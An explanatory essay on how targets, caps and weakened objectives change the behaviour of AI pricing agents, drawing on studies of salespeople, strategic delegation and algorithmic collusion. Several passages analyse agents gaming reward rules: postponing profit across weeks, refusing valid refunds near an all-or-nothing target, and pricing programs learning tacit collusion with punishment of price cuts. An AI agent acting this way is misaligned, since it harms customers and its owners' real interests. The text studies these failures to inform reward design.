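RealPage's marketing gives a rough idea of how much landlords thought they could gain in the rental market. According to the complaint reprinted in the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), the company told prospective clients that access to competitors' data would help them outperform rival properties by 2% to 7%. This is a sales claim rather than a measurement, and owners had no right to any part of the gain that came from coordination. An ordinary shop could get a more useful estimate by widening the limits at a few randomly chosen branches and comparing their profits,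 refunds and complaints with those of the other branches.

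## What do revenue targets and capped rewards change?

Tying an agent to a reference policy helps only if there is a manager worth copying, whereas a revenue target requires only the amount that counts as enough. Suppose the example shop's figures are weekly and the owner sets a profit target of 1,200. If the agent spends nothing on service, every price from 40 to 80 meets the target. Consumer surplus is 1,800 at a price of 40 and 200 at a price of 80, so who benefits depends on how the agent chooses among acceptable prices.

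| Price | Profit before service | Most the agent can spend on service | Consumer surplus | Owner's total if it spends that much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| 50 | 1,500 | 300 | 1,250 | 1,893 |
| 60 | 1,600 | 400 | 800 | 2,000 |
| 70 | 1,500 | 300 | 450 | 1,893 |
| 80 | 1,200 | 0 | 200 | 1,200 |

At a price of 60, the target leaves 400 for service, which is the ideal amount. But the agent doesn't have to spend it, because charging 60 and spending nothing also meets the target.

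An agent with a revenue target is indifferent among plans that meet the target, so its choice depends on how its software breaks ties, not on what the owner wants. If the software picks the most profitable of these plans, the agent chooses as it would have without the target.

If the agent stops at the first acceptable plan it finds, the result depends on where it started. In the earlier training example, each round raised the price and cut service. Profit passes 1,200 in the sixth round, when the agent still spends 280 on service. The owner's total is then about 1,880, close to the best on that path (1,920) and well above the 1,590 after twenty rounds.

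Choosing at random also helps in this shop. If every acceptable combination of price and service spending is equally likely, the agent spends an average of 160 on service. The owner's total then averages about 1,830, compared with 1,600 under an agent that maximizes profit.

Random choice is a poor way to protect refunds, though. If the plans also differ in the share of valid refunds that the agent refuses, an agent that chooses at random will refuse half of them or more on average. The owner can avoid this by having the agent draw only from a good manager's past decisions that met the target. This limits expected harm in the same way as the quantilizer.

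A fixed target can also become outdated. If the shop's unit cost doubles to 40, the most it can earn is 900, so no plan reaches 1,200.

### Four agents with the same target

Several kinds of agent can pursue a profit target of 1,200. One accepts any plan with an expected profit of at least 1,200. Another maximizes the chance of earning at least 1,200. A third aims for an expected profit of exactly 1,200. A fourth maximizes a capped reward, which counts profit only up to 1,200.

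When results are certain, three of these agents are satisfied with the same plans. The agent that aims for exactly 1,200 differs because it has to get rid of any excess. When results are uncertain, all four can behave differently from one another. Suppose the shop has three plans.

| Plan | Expected profit | Chance of reaching 1,200 | Expected reward with a cap of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe: 1,150 for certain | 1,150 | 0% | 1,150 |
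| Likely: 90% chance of 1,200, otherwise nothing | 1,080 | 90% | 1,080 |
| Bold: even chance of 2,000 or 600 | 1,300 | 50% | 900 |

The agent with the capped reward chooses the safe plan. The agent that maximizes its chance of success chooses the likely plan and risks earning nothing to gain an extra 50. The agent that requires an expected profit of at least 1,200 accepts only the bold plan. The agent that aims for exactly 1,200 can choose the bold plan a third of the time and the safe plan otherwise.

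If the shop could also earn 1,200 for certain, the capped agent would prefer that to the bold plan, even though the bold plan earns more on average. The agent gets no extra reward for revenue above the cap but still loses reward in a bad week, so it takes fewer risks with profit. An owner who can easily survive a bad week may not want that caution.

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between scoring the average result and averaging the scores of individual results. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for every unit that weekly profit is above or below 1,200. If profit is equally likely to be 2,000 or 400, it averages 1,200, so the agent gets a perfect score when the owner scores the average. But profit misses the target by 800 every week, so the agent loses 800 points a week when the owner scores each week separately. An owner with weekly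 bills should score each week separately.

Vamplew and colleagues suggest a score of this kind for agents with a single objective. They point out that such an agent would still maximize what it is rewarded for if the reward only rose more slowly at high levels, but would not if the reward fell beyond the target. In the shop, the agent would then have a reason to give up the extra 400. It could spend the 400 on service, but it would score just as well by charging 80 and driving customers away.

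They also propose training an agent for many target levels at once, so that the owner can compare the resulting behaviour before choosing a level. A target for a whole period makes the value of the next sale depend on earlier ones, so the agent needs to track its running total.

### A cap and a small counterweight

A cap does not remove the incentive to neglect a duty if there is still some chance of missing the cap. Suppose a week ends with a profit of either 1,200 or nothing, and the agent can raise its chance of success from 99% to 99.9% by refusing valid refunds. Refusing them raises the expected reward by 0.009 × 1,200 = 10.8. An agent with no other objective will therefore refuse the refunds, however much customer trust the owner loses.

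However, the cap makes the incentive to earn more profit much weaker, which matters when something opposes it. Suppose the shop's weekly profit follows a bell curve around its expected level, with a standard deviation of 100. Extra profit counts only in weeks that would otherwise end below the cap, so one more unit raises the reward, on average, by the probability of such a week. If the agent charges 60 and spends nothing on service, that probability is about 1 in 30,000. With only the cap, the agent still spends nothing on service, because even a tiny gain is better than none.

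If the agent also gives a 1% weight to the value of service, it would spend only 0.04 on service without a cap. With the cap, it spends about 180, and the owner's total rises from about 1,610 to about 1,960. Under the cap, the agent loses so little reward by giving up profit that even a very small weight on service is enough to make it spend more there.

A language model's habit of honest dealing could counterbalance the revenue objective. But a capped reward also gives bad habits more influence, so an owner should find out how the agent behaves when profit hardly matters.

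### Caps per sale, per week and in total

The effect of a cap also depends on what it covers. If the shop rewards the agent for at most 30 of profit on each sale, the agent gains nothing by charging more than 50 and would lose customers, so it charges exactly 50. The shop gives up 100 of its 1,600 profit, and buyers gain 450. A cap per sale works like a price ceiling in this shop, and it also removes the reward for overcharging a single customer. But the agent could get around the cap by splitting one large order into several small ones, and the agent still has no reason to spend on service.

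A weekly cap gives the agent an incentive to move sales between weeks. The table compares a cap of 1,200 a week with a cap of 2,400 over two weeks.

| Profit in the two weeks | Amount counted with a weekly cap | Amount counted with a two-week cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 and 1,000 | 2,200 | 2,400 |
| 1,300 and 1,200 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| 2,000 and 500 | 1,700 | 2,400 |

If the agent postpones 200 of profit from the first week to the second, it moves from the first row to the second. The shop earns nothing extra, but the agent's reward rises by 200. A pricing agent could do this by charging too much this week and announcing a discount for the next. With the two-week cap, it would have no reason to postpone the profit.

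Longer periods have a different drawback. A cap of 62,400 for the year equals 1,200 a week, and a shop that earns 1,600 a week reaches it after 39 weeks. If the agent values early rewards even slightly more than later ones, it will maximize profit and neglect service until then. After that, it has no reason to earn anything for the remaining 13 weeks.

### Why pressure peaks just below a target

The rewards in the next table all depend on profit, but they give an agent different incentives to refuse a valid refund of 10. Each figure is the expected gain from refusing. Profit again has a standard deviation of 100. The all-or-nothing reward is 1,200 if profit reaches 1,200. The smooth reward is proportional to the square root of profit, scaled so that an extra unit of profit is worth 1 when profit is 1,200.

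| Reward | Expected profit of 1,000 | Expected profit of 1,200 | Expected profit of 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All profit | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All-or-nothing at 1,200 | 7.2 | 47.8 | 5.9 |
| Capped at 1,200 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Smooth concave | 11.0 | 10.0 | 9.3 |

When the week is on course to finish right at the target, the temptation to refuse the refund is nearly five times as strong with the all-or-nothing reward as with ordinary profit. Far from the target, it is weaker than with ordinary profit, because an extra 10 is unlikely to decide whether the agent reaches the target. If the agent already knows that it is 10 short, refusing the refund gains it the whole 1,200.

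The capped reward has no such peak, because missing the cap by 10 lowers the reward by only 10. The smooth reward is concave, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. It has neither a peak nor a point where further effort suddenly stops raising the reward, but it relieves little of the pressure in a good week, since an extra unit still adds 0.93 at 1,400. In a bad week, it gives the agent slightly more incentive to refuse refunds than ordinary profit would. A more sharply curved reward would relieve more pressure in good weeks and add more in bad ones.

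A smooth concave reward also discourages gambling, though a square root does so only mildly. Under a square-root reward, a certain 1,200 scores just above an even chance of 2,000 or 600.

People cheat most when they narrowly miss a goal. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (2004), Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma asked 154 students to make words from seven letters in one-minute rounds. They told some students to do their best and gave others a goal of nine words, which only about a tenth of people had reached in a pilot study. Some of those with a goal also earned $2 each time they met it. The students then checked their own work and reported whether they had made nine words. They believed nobody could compare their reports with their work, but a unique set of letters in the last round let the researchers match the two.

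Students who had made exactly eight valid words claimed to have reached nine in 15% of cases with no goal, 34% with an unpaid goal and 48% with a paid one. Some students lied about missing the goal in some rounds and admitted it in others. They had made an average of 7.5 words in the rounds they lied about and 5 in the rounds where they told the truth.

Schweitzer and colleagues suggest this is because a small exaggeration is easier to justify than a large one and a near miss is more painful to admit. Even without payment, a goal increased false claims, and the overall difference between paid and unpaid goals was not statistically significant. Most students never overstated their results, even in the paid-goal group, where 30% did so at least once. The goals did not significantly increase the number of valid words students produced, although the one-minute limit left little room for extra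 effort.

A pricing program feels no disappointment at a near miss, so the psychological explanation does not apply to it, but the arithmetic of an all-or-nothing reward does. The American retailer Sears had a similar problem in the early 1990s, after it set difficult goals for the advisers in its car-repair shops. Schweitzer and colleagues cite an investigation in which California regulators found that the shops had performed unnecessary repairs 90% of the time. Sears's chairman admitted that the goals had contributed to the problem.

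Targets can also distort decisions beyond selling itself. Benson (2013) used data from 244 firms to study sales managers who were close to a quota, the level of sales their pay plan required (*Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*). These managers had a personal reason to keep weak salespeople or lower those employees' quotas. Benson estimates that this motive explains 13% to 15% of quota adjustments and retentions among poor performers.

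### Quotas, discounts and doctor visits

The best evidence on prices comes from software salespeople, who acted as pricing agents because they could negotiate discounts. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a leading vendor whose commission rate rose as a salesperson sold more. Salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would earn them more, which cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue.

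The scheme had rising commission rates instead of a single bonus at a threshold, but it also rewarded careful timing. Suppose a salesperson earns 2% on the first $1 million deal of a quarter, 4% on the second, 6% on the third and 8% on the fourth. Four deals in one quarter earn $200,000, while one deal in each of four quarters earns $80,000. The extra $120,000 gives the salesperson a reason to give away a lot of the company's money to close all four deals in the same quarter. A cap on commission instead encourages salespeople to spread sales across quarters.

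According to *The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014), a former software executive's summary of Larkin's study, the data cover nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, with an average discount of more than 30%. A reader with long experience in the industry replied that such discounts are mainly caused by managers, who have to approve them and are under pressure to meet quarterly targets. That may explain part of the general rise in discounts at the end of a quarter. But Larkin compared what each salesperson would have earned if the same deal had closed a quarter earlier or later, so the result does not depend only on the time of year.

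Removing a quota can increase revenue. The economists Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair modelled the behaviour of every salesperson at a large American maker of contact lenses. Rigoglioso (2011) reports in an article for Stanford's business school that salespeople had a reason to save further sales for the next period if they had already met the quota or had no hope of meeting it. The company introduced a plan without quotas at the start of 2009, and its revenue rose by 9%, or about $1 million a month.

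That figure covers a change over time at one company, so other market changes could explain part of it. Misra and Nair also warn that removing quotas may not suit every firm. The article reports higher revenue and happier sales staff, but does not cover duties the company did not measure.

Misra and Nair also advised removing ceilings on incentive pay, according to Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013), whose own field study shows why that could be a mistake. Kishore's team persuaded a drug company in an emerging economy to replace a bonus with a commission. Under the bonus plan, salespeople who met their quarterly quota received a lump sum worth about 2.5% of it, and nothing extra for selling more. Under the commission plan, they earned 8.33% of all sales above 70% of the old quota. Both plans paid the same for sales exactly equal to the old quota, but only the commission kept rising with sales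 beyond it.

The salespeople's two main tasks were visiting pharmacies, which produced orders quickly, and visiting doctors, which had no measurable effect on immediate sales but built loyalty that the company valued. The company counted the visits to doctors and enforced a minimum, but did not pay for them.

| Average visits per day by salespeople who reached the quota | Before reaching it | After reaching it |
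|---|---|---|
| Doctors, under the bonus | 8.02 | 12.98 |
| Doctors, under the commission | 8.50 | 6.86 |
| Pharmacies, under the bonus | 6.30 | 3.37 |
| Pharmacies, under the commission | 6.27 | 8.45 |

Salespeople who had met the quota moved their effort to the unpaid task under the bonus and away from it under the commission. The response to the bonus is similar to the behaviour of the worker on a fixed wage, and the paper's theory derives it in the same way, by assuming that salespeople with nothing to gain either way will choose to visit doctors. A pricing agent that has met its target will turn to service only if its designers give it a similar preference.

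Under the commission, measured sales rose by about 24% per salesperson after adjustment for season and territory, but the average number of doctor visits fell by about a fifth. The study did not estimate the value of the lost visits, so it can't show which plan was better for the company in the long run.

The bonus also protected doctor visits partly because it was hard to earn. Salespeople met the bonus quota in 14% of cases, compared with 60% for the lower commission quota. Those who missed the bonus quota still made about 10 doctor visits a day, more than those who met it made before reaching it. A target that is out of reach also weakens the incentive to sell, though few owners would choose this way to protect service.

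Salespeople also shifted sales between quarters under the bonus. Teams that had already met the quota sold about a third less than usual in the last month of the quarter and about a third more the next month. Teams that could still reach the quota with extra effort appeared to bring sales forward from the next quarter. There was much less evidence of this shifting under the commission.

These findings come from one company without a separate control group, and the salespeople reported their own visits, subject to random checks. But market conditions don't easily explain the contrast in doctor visits, because it appears within each plan, before and after people reached the quota.

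People also respond to how an employer presents a target. *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank, 2020) reports a randomized trial at 294 car dealerships that compared ordinary bonuses with bonuses paid in advance and taken back if the dealer missed the target. Paying in advance reduced sales by an estimated 5%, partly because it increased gaming. The two versions are equivalent for a program that maximizes expected reward, because the advance adds the same constant to every outcome. Evidence from people is therefore a better guide to how a program will respond to the shape of a reward than to its presentation.

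### Planning for an expected total

An agent can aim for a result without maximizing anything. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that is given one or more measures, such as profit and service spending, and a range of acceptable expected totals, called an aspiration. At each step, the agent works out which totals it could still reach, chooses an action, and carries the remaining aspiration to the next step.

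Suppose the shop's agent sets prices for two weeks and aims for an expected total profit of exactly 2,400. Each week, it can charge 60, 50, 40, 30 or 20, for a profit of 1,600, 1,500, 1,200, 700 or 0 respectively.

In the first week, the agent charges 60 and earns 1,600. Its two-week total can still be anything from 1,600 to 3,200, so 2,400 remains possible, and it carries an aspiration of 800 into the second week. It then picks 40, which would earn 1,200. Because this is more than 800, the agent balances it with a price that would earn less than 800, such as 30, which would earn 700. Charging 40 with a probability of 20% and 30 with a probability of 80% gives an expected profit of 800 for the week. The two-week total will be either 2,800 or 2,300, with an average of 2,400.

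The guarantee therefore covers the average across runs, and any single run can miss the target. With a single measure, the method also adjusts for luck by keeping the aspiration at the same relative position between the lowest and highest totals still possible. Suppose that position is halfway. If demand is weak and the agent can still earn between 0 and 800, it aims for 400. If demand is strong and it can earn between 0 and 2,400, it aims for 1,200. This means the agent does not try to make up for bad luck by pressing customers harder, as a salesperson just short of a quota might.

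An aspiration leaves the agent a lot of freedom, and the algorithm gives as much probability as it can to the action the agent chooses freely. Dima and colleagues suggest several secondary criteria for that choice:

- The agent can prefer actions that make the final total less variable.
- It can stay close to a default policy, such as one learned from people doing similar work.
- It can avoid situations with a high disordering potential, from which it could make the future very unpredictable if it failed or tried to do so.
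- It can choose partly at random, since a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

They advise against maximizing any of these criteria, because a safety measure, like a profit measure, can be incomplete. Instead, the agent combines the criteria into a score and is less likely to take actions with worse scores.

An owner who uses several measures could ask for an expected profit between 1,100 and 1,300 and service spending of at least 300. The method can also limit the probability of an event, such as wrongly refusing a refund. But these targets and limits cover only the duties the owner has managed to measure, and any others depend on the secondary criteria.

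The algorithm needs a complete model of a finite environment in which no situation recurs. Including the date in each situation can prevent exact repetition, but few shops know the probability of every response to every price. Dima and colleagues proved that an aspiration that is feasible at the start stays feasible throughout. They ran numerical experiments that mostly examined how much computation the algorithm needs, and reported only preliminary results for a version that learns with a single measure. None of this work tests whether the secondary criteria prevent harm.

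Other researchers have studied targets mainly as a way to learn faster. In *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018) give each action a score of n(E − R), where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action, E is the action's average reward so far, and R is the target. The agent takes the action with the highest score. With a target of 0.3, an action tried seven times with an average of 0.4 scores 0.7, while one tried twice with an average of 0.6 scores 0.6. The agent therefore stays with the familiar action, although the other has a higher average. With a target of 0.7, the scores are −2.1 and −0.2, so the agent explores the less familiar action.

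They prove that, after enough trials, this agent always chooses an action whose true average exceeds the target, if there is one. If there isn't, it never settles on one action. With true averages of 0.6 and 0.4 and a target of 0.7, it would keep choosing the worse action about a quarter of the time. A shop with an unreachable profit target could therefore keep experimenting with its customers' prices indefinitely. If the target lies between the true averages of the best and second-best actions, the agent has to find the best action to reach it, so the target no longer restrains the agent.

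In *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi (2024) extended this approach to neural networks. They tested it on balancing a pole on a cart and on finding a single reward in a branching maze, and it did as well as standard methods or better. In the pole task, they set the target at 195 steps out of a possible 200, close to the maximum. Once their agent meets its target, it explores less and favours the action with the highest estimated value. The experiments are good evidence that a target can speed up learning, but neither task included a side effect that the agent could avoid by accepting a lower reward.

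## What happens when sellers with weakened objectives compete?

The example shop has had no competitors so far. If it has a rival, weakening its pricing agent's objective also changes what the rival charges, which affects both the cost to the owner and the benefit to buyers.

Suppose two shops, A and B, sell similar products at a unit cost of 20. The number of units each shop sells is 60 minus its own price plus half the other shop's price. If a shop charges p and its rival charges r, the shop's profit is (p − 20)(60 − p + r/2). This profit changes with p at the rate 80 − 2p + r/2, which is zero when p = 40 + r/4, so an agent that maximizes profit charges that price. When the rival changes its price, the agent changes its own by a quarter as much.

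An agent that puts weight w on profit and the rest on revenue maximizes (p − 20w) times sales, so it behaves as if its unit cost were 20w. With equal weights, that cost is 10, and the agent charges 35 + r/4. Consumer surplus in the table covers the buyers of both shops.

| Objectives | Price at A | Price at B | A's profit | B's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents maximize profit | 53.3 | 53.3 | 1,111 | 1,111 | 2,222 |
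| A weighs profit and revenue equally | 48 | 52 | 1,064 | 1,024 | 2,456 |
| Both weigh them equally | 46.7 | 46.7 | 978 | 978 | 2,689 |
| A maximizes 1.2 × profit − 0.2 × revenue | 55.5 | 53.9 | 1,116 | 1,147 | 2,135 |
| Both maximize 1.2 × profit − 0.2 × revenue | 56 | 56 | 1,152 | 1,152 | 2,048 |
| Both maximize their joint profit | 70 | 70 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,250 |

When only A's owner weakens the objective, A loses 47. About 25 of that comes from A's own lower price, and the other 22 comes from B's response. B's owner, who changed nothing, loses 87, and buyers gain 234.

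A small price cut costs a shop without competitors almost nothing. Here, cutting the price by 1 from 53.3 costs A about 5 because B follows, whereas it would cost only 1 if B's price stayed the same. So an owner with a close rival should expect even a mild softening of the objective to have a noticeable cost.

### Why an owner might want a less eager agent

B's response also gives A's owner a reason to change the objective in the opposite direction. An agent that maximizes 1.2 times profit minus 0.2 times revenue behaves as though its unit cost were 24. It charges more, B raises its price too, and A earns 5 more than it would by maximizing profit. B gains 36 without any change to its own objective. If both owners choose this objective, each gains 41 and buyers lose 174, even if the owners never communicate.

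In what economists call strategic delegation, an owner gives an agent an objective other than profit because of how rivals will respond. Vickers described the idea in 1985 for firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. According to *Behavioral Economics as Applied to Firms* (Armstrong and Huck, 2010), Vickers showed that an owner can use a manager's contract to commit the firm to aggressive selling, but that all the firms end up worse off if every owner does so.

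Suppose the two shops in the example decide how much to stock, and prices then adjust until everything sells. Two profit-maximizing agents earn 1,200 each. If A's agent gives revenue a quarter of the weight, A stocks more, B stocks less in response, and A earns 1,205 while B earns 1,160. If both owners do this, each earns about 1,166, and consumer surplus rises from 1,800 to about 1,985.

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, found that when firms choose quantities, owners reward managers for producing more than profit would justify, which makes the market more competitive. If firms choose prices instead, owners do the reverse and the market moves towards collusion. An owner whose agent sets prices therefore has an incentive to give it an objective that makes buyers worse off, while an owner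 who commits to capacity first, as a hotel might, could profit from a weakened objective that also helps buyers.

Strategic delegation works only if the rival responds. Armstrong and Huck note that, in the quantity case, rivals have to observe the manager's contract. Pricing programs may not need to observe each other's objectives, because they can adjust to each other's prices. Armstrong and Huck describe a model of this kind by Al-Najjar, Baliga and Besanko, in which managers mistakenly include overheads in the unit cost. This raises their firms' profits for the same reason that acting as though the unit cost were 24 helps A.

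The experimental evidence on these theories is mixed. Armstrong and Huck report that markups were 30% higher when Offerman and Potters charged participants an entry fee before they competed on price, although the fee should not have affected the best price. The fee had no effect on participants without a rival. But when Huck, Müller and Normann tested aggressive contracts in quantity competition, participants playing managers with weaker contracts fought back instead of accepting lower pay, and the theory's predictions failed. The theory might describe programs better than people, because programs do not resent an unequal contract.

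Strategic delegation also offers a less benign explanation for weak incentive pay than Holmstrom and Milgrom's. In *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Aggarwal and Samwick argue that shareholders limit executives' incentives because strong ones would intensify competition. Weak incentives of this kind benefit shareholders but raise prices for buyers.

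### Caps, targets and good-enough prices

A capped reward can help sellers collude. Spagnolo finds in *Managerial Incentives and Collusive Behaviour* that capped bonus plans can make collusion sustainable no matter how little managers value the future.

Suppose both agents charge 70, and each will switch permanently to 53.3 if the other undercuts it. A's most profitable undercutting price is 57.5, which raises its weekly profit from 1,250 to 1,406 for one week, after which the profit falls to 1,111. Without a cap on its reward, A's agent keeps charging 70 only if it values each week's reward at 53% or more of the previous week's. With the reward capped at 1,250 a week, undercutting gains the agent nothing and lowers its reward by 139 in every later week, so even a very impatient agent keeps charging 70.

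Each owner then earns 139 more a week than under competition, and buyers lose 972. An owner who objects to coordination still hasn't got what they wanted. A cap of 1,000 would not support collusion in this way, because both agents reach it at competitive prices and would lose no reward in a price war. But they would also have no reason to compete if prices were already high.

A profit target can raise prices too, even one well below the 1,600 that a shop could earn without competitors. In the duopoly, neither agent can earn 1,200 unless the other charges at least 58.6, so both can meet a target of 1,200 only at prices well above 53.3.

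An agent could stop searching once its profit is within a ninth of the best available. If two such agents both charge 70, neither changes its price, because each earns 1,250, which is eight ninths of the best available profit of 1,406. They would also stay at any other shared price from 40 to 70. At 40, each owner earns 800 and consumer surplus is 3,200. Whether this tolerance harms the owners or the buyers therefore depends on where prices start.

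Armstrong and Huck consider a similar case in which firms compete on quantity, and a firm gains 1/64 by breaking away from the monopoly outcome. They describe this gain as about 6% of the firm's share of the monopoly profit, but that share is 1/8, so the gain is 12.5% of it. The gain is about 6% of the whole monopoly profit. Firms therefore have to be more tolerant of forgone profit than Armstrong and Huck suggest, though not implausibly so.

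When products are identical, a much smaller tolerance can raise prices. Perfect optimizers would compete the price down to cost and make no profit. Armstrong and Huck report Baye and Morgan's result that two sellers who tolerate a shortfall of just 1% of the monopoly profit can each expect to earn more than 25% of it. Baye and Morgan also considered sellers that choose partly at random but favour more profitable prices, much like an agent with a KL penalty. These sellers also charge more than cost, so weaker optimization of either kind benefits owners and harms buyers in such a market. Both models fitted laboratory data better than perfect optimization did.

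### Keeping up with the average

An owner might ask only that the agent do as well as the average business. *Keeping up with the Joneses* (Huw Dixon, 2000) shows how this can raise prices across an economy.

The model has many identical markets with two firms in each. A firm keeps its current strategy as long as its profit meets an aspiration level, and otherwise experiments. In the long run, the aspiration level is at least the average profit in the economy, because investors would not accept less. Dixon proves that, under fairly general conditions, every market ends up at the joint-profit maximum, even though the firms never make an agreement and need not know that they have competitors.

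To see why, suppose there are 100 copies of the two-shop market, and each agent can charge only 53.3 or 70. Both agents charge 70 in ten of the markets and 53.3 in the rest. Average profit is 1,125, so agents earning 1,111 are below average and pick a price at random. In about a quarter of their markets, both pick 70, after which they earn 1,250 and stop experimenting.

Undercutting is profitable at first. An agent that charges 53.3 against a rival's 70 earns 1,389, while the rival earns 833. But the rival then experiments and eventually charges 53.3 too, so both earn less than average and start experimenting again. Both agents are satisfied only when both charge 70. This outcome spreads to about three quarters of the markets after ten rounds and more than nine tenths after twenty.

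Dixon's examples show what can stop this drift:

- No market may ever reach the joint maximum. If every agent starts at 53.3, they all earn exactly the average and nobody moves.
- The firms may never try some strategies. If dissatisfied firms always make the most profitable reply to their rival, no further markets become collusive. Even a tiny chance of other choices restores the drift.
- The highest joint profit may require one firm to earn more than the other. In one example of this kind, markets keep changing and never settle.
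- One firm may have higher costs. It then earns less than average even when both collude, so it keeps experimenting unless its owner accepts a lower profit.
- Aspirations may be too high. Firms that all want more than an equal share of the joint maximum cannot all be satisfied.

The drift can also be slow. Dixon simulated firms with 21 possible output levels, only one of which was collusive. When both firms in a market experimented at random, they had about a 1 in 440 chance of both choosing it. A shop with hundreds of possible prices would probably not reach the collusive outcome through random experiments in any useful time.

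The outcome depends on what the agent's profits are compared with. Oechssler (2001), in *Cooperation as a Result of Learning with Aspiration Levels*, also finds that firms come to collude when they aspire to the average profit of the whole population. In models that Dixon reviews, firms that base their aspirations on their own past profits can settle at several outcomes, only some of them cooperative. Vega-Redondo (1997) showed that firms that imitate the most successful competitor in their own market end up at competitive prices.

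Telling agents to beat their rival also lowers prices. If each agent in the two-shop example maximizes its own profit minus the other's, both charge 45. Each owner earns about 938, 174 less than under ordinary profit maximization, and buyers gain 590. Telling an agent to match the average business can be much worse for buyers than telling it to beat the shop across the street, even though it sounds gentler.

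### Programs that learn by trial and error

Most research on collusion between pricing programs uses Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a running estimate of how much each price will earn, usually charges the price with the highest estimate, and sometimes experiments with another. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020), pairs of these programs learned to charge prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts, without being instructed to.

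Something similar may have happened at petrol stations in Germany. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites a study by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose by 28% in local markets with two stations once both used pricing software. Prices did not change in local monopolies, where there was no competition to lose.

Prices can rise even without punishment if two programs try the same prices at the same time. Suppose the two shops use identical programs that always charge the same price. Each shop earns 1,111 when both charge 53.3 and 1,250 when both charge 70. Neither program ever tries 53.3 while the other charges 70, so neither learns that undercutting would earn 1,389, and both settle at 70.

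This seems to explain much of the pattern in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026), which ran several online learning methods against each other and found lasting high prices only when a few sellers used the same version of certain methods. One was UCB, which adds a bonus to its estimates for prices it has rarely tried, then picks the price with the highest total, without any randomness. Three methods that choose partly at random reached competitive prices. Prices also fell quickly when sellers used different methods, and the effect of UCB was much weaker with more than three sellers.

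Bichler and colleagues also proved that a large class of methods converges to competitive prices, or prices next to them, in standard models of price competition. These methods almost never choose a price whose average profit so far is clearly lower than another's. Strongly optimizing each seller's own profit can therefore protect buyers, as long as the sellers learn independently.

A limit on daily price changes gives an owner time to notice mistakes, but it may also make it easier for two agents to raise prices together. Armstrong and Huck describe a rule under which a firm repeats its last change if profit rose and reverses it if profit fell. If firms can adjust only at a fixed rate, this rule leads them towards collusion. In the two-shop example, if both agents raise the price from 53.3 to 54.3, each earns about 16 more, so both raise it again.

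An owner can also control how much the agent explores. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) cites earlier work in which two Q-learning programs cooperate when they explore little but not when they explore a lot. Conjeaud then lets each owner choose the exploration rate before the programs start. In every equilibrium, both owners earn strictly more than they would under competition.

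The owners choose more exploration than would maximize their combined profits, because a program that explores more learns sooner that undercutting is profitable and can take advantage of a slower rival that is still cooperating. When the programs set prices, this rivalry benefits buyers, but prices stay above the competitive level.

A penalty that keeps an agent's choices partly random doesn't reliably prevent collusion either. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied a more advanced method that limits the KL divergence between the agent's policy and one that chooses every price equally often. The agent can still choose less randomly where it confidently predicts a high profit. In 36% of the cases tested, two such agents reached high prices within about 50,000 periods and learned punishments that made undercutting unprofitable. If prices were set hourly,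 that would take almost six years, whereas the roughly one million periods that Calvano's programs needed would take more than a century.

When punishments did not support the high prices, undercutting typically raised profit by only hundredths of a percent. An agent that ignored such small gains would have left those prices in place, benefiting its owner at buyers' expense.

Owners may also undermine collusion themselves. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had 300 people act as firms in two-seller markets. Buyers would pay up to 4. If both firms charged 4, each earned 120 a round, but a firm that undercut the other by charging 3 earned 180. Some participants could use a program that had already learned to collude. It charged 4 as long as both firms had done so, responded to a cut by charging 1, and returned to 4 once both had charged 1.

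One group could hand over all pricing to this program, another could accept or override its suggestions, and a third had no access to it. In the first of five games, prices were highest in the group that could hand over pricing. By the last game, both groups with access to the program had significantly lower prices than the group without it. Participants had repeatedly overridden its suggestions or undercut its prices, and fewer of them chose to use it as the games went on.

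## Do language-model agents charge less when given a softer goal?

The programs in the last section pursued objectives written as formulas. A language-model agent receives its goal in words, so an owner who wants less emphasis on profit has to find wording that achieves this. An instruction such as "make a good profit, but treat customers fairly" gives profit no fixed numerical weight. Even if the owner writes that profit should count for 75%, the model may not calculate a weighted sum, and it usually doesn't know the demand curve it would need to do so. The owner has to run the agent and look at its prices to see what effect the wording has.

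In the example shop, the owner can convert a price back into a weight. Rearranging the formula for the blend of profit and consumer surplus gives

w = (100 − p)/(220 − 3p).

If the agent charges 55 under the fairness instruction, it acts as though profit had a weight of 45/55, or about 0.82. Suppose the unit cost then doubles from 20 to 40. An agent with a fixed weight of 0.82 would charge about 66. If the language model instead charges 70, the profit-maximizing price at that cost, it no longer gives customers any weight, even though the instruction is the same. An owner therefore needs to test an instruction at several costs and levels of demand.

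At a unit cost of 20, a price above 60 leaves both the shop and its customers worse off than a price of 60 would, so it is not the best price under any blend that gives positive weight to both. In experiments, some well-meant instructions have led agents to set prices of this kind.

### Several goals for the same two sellers

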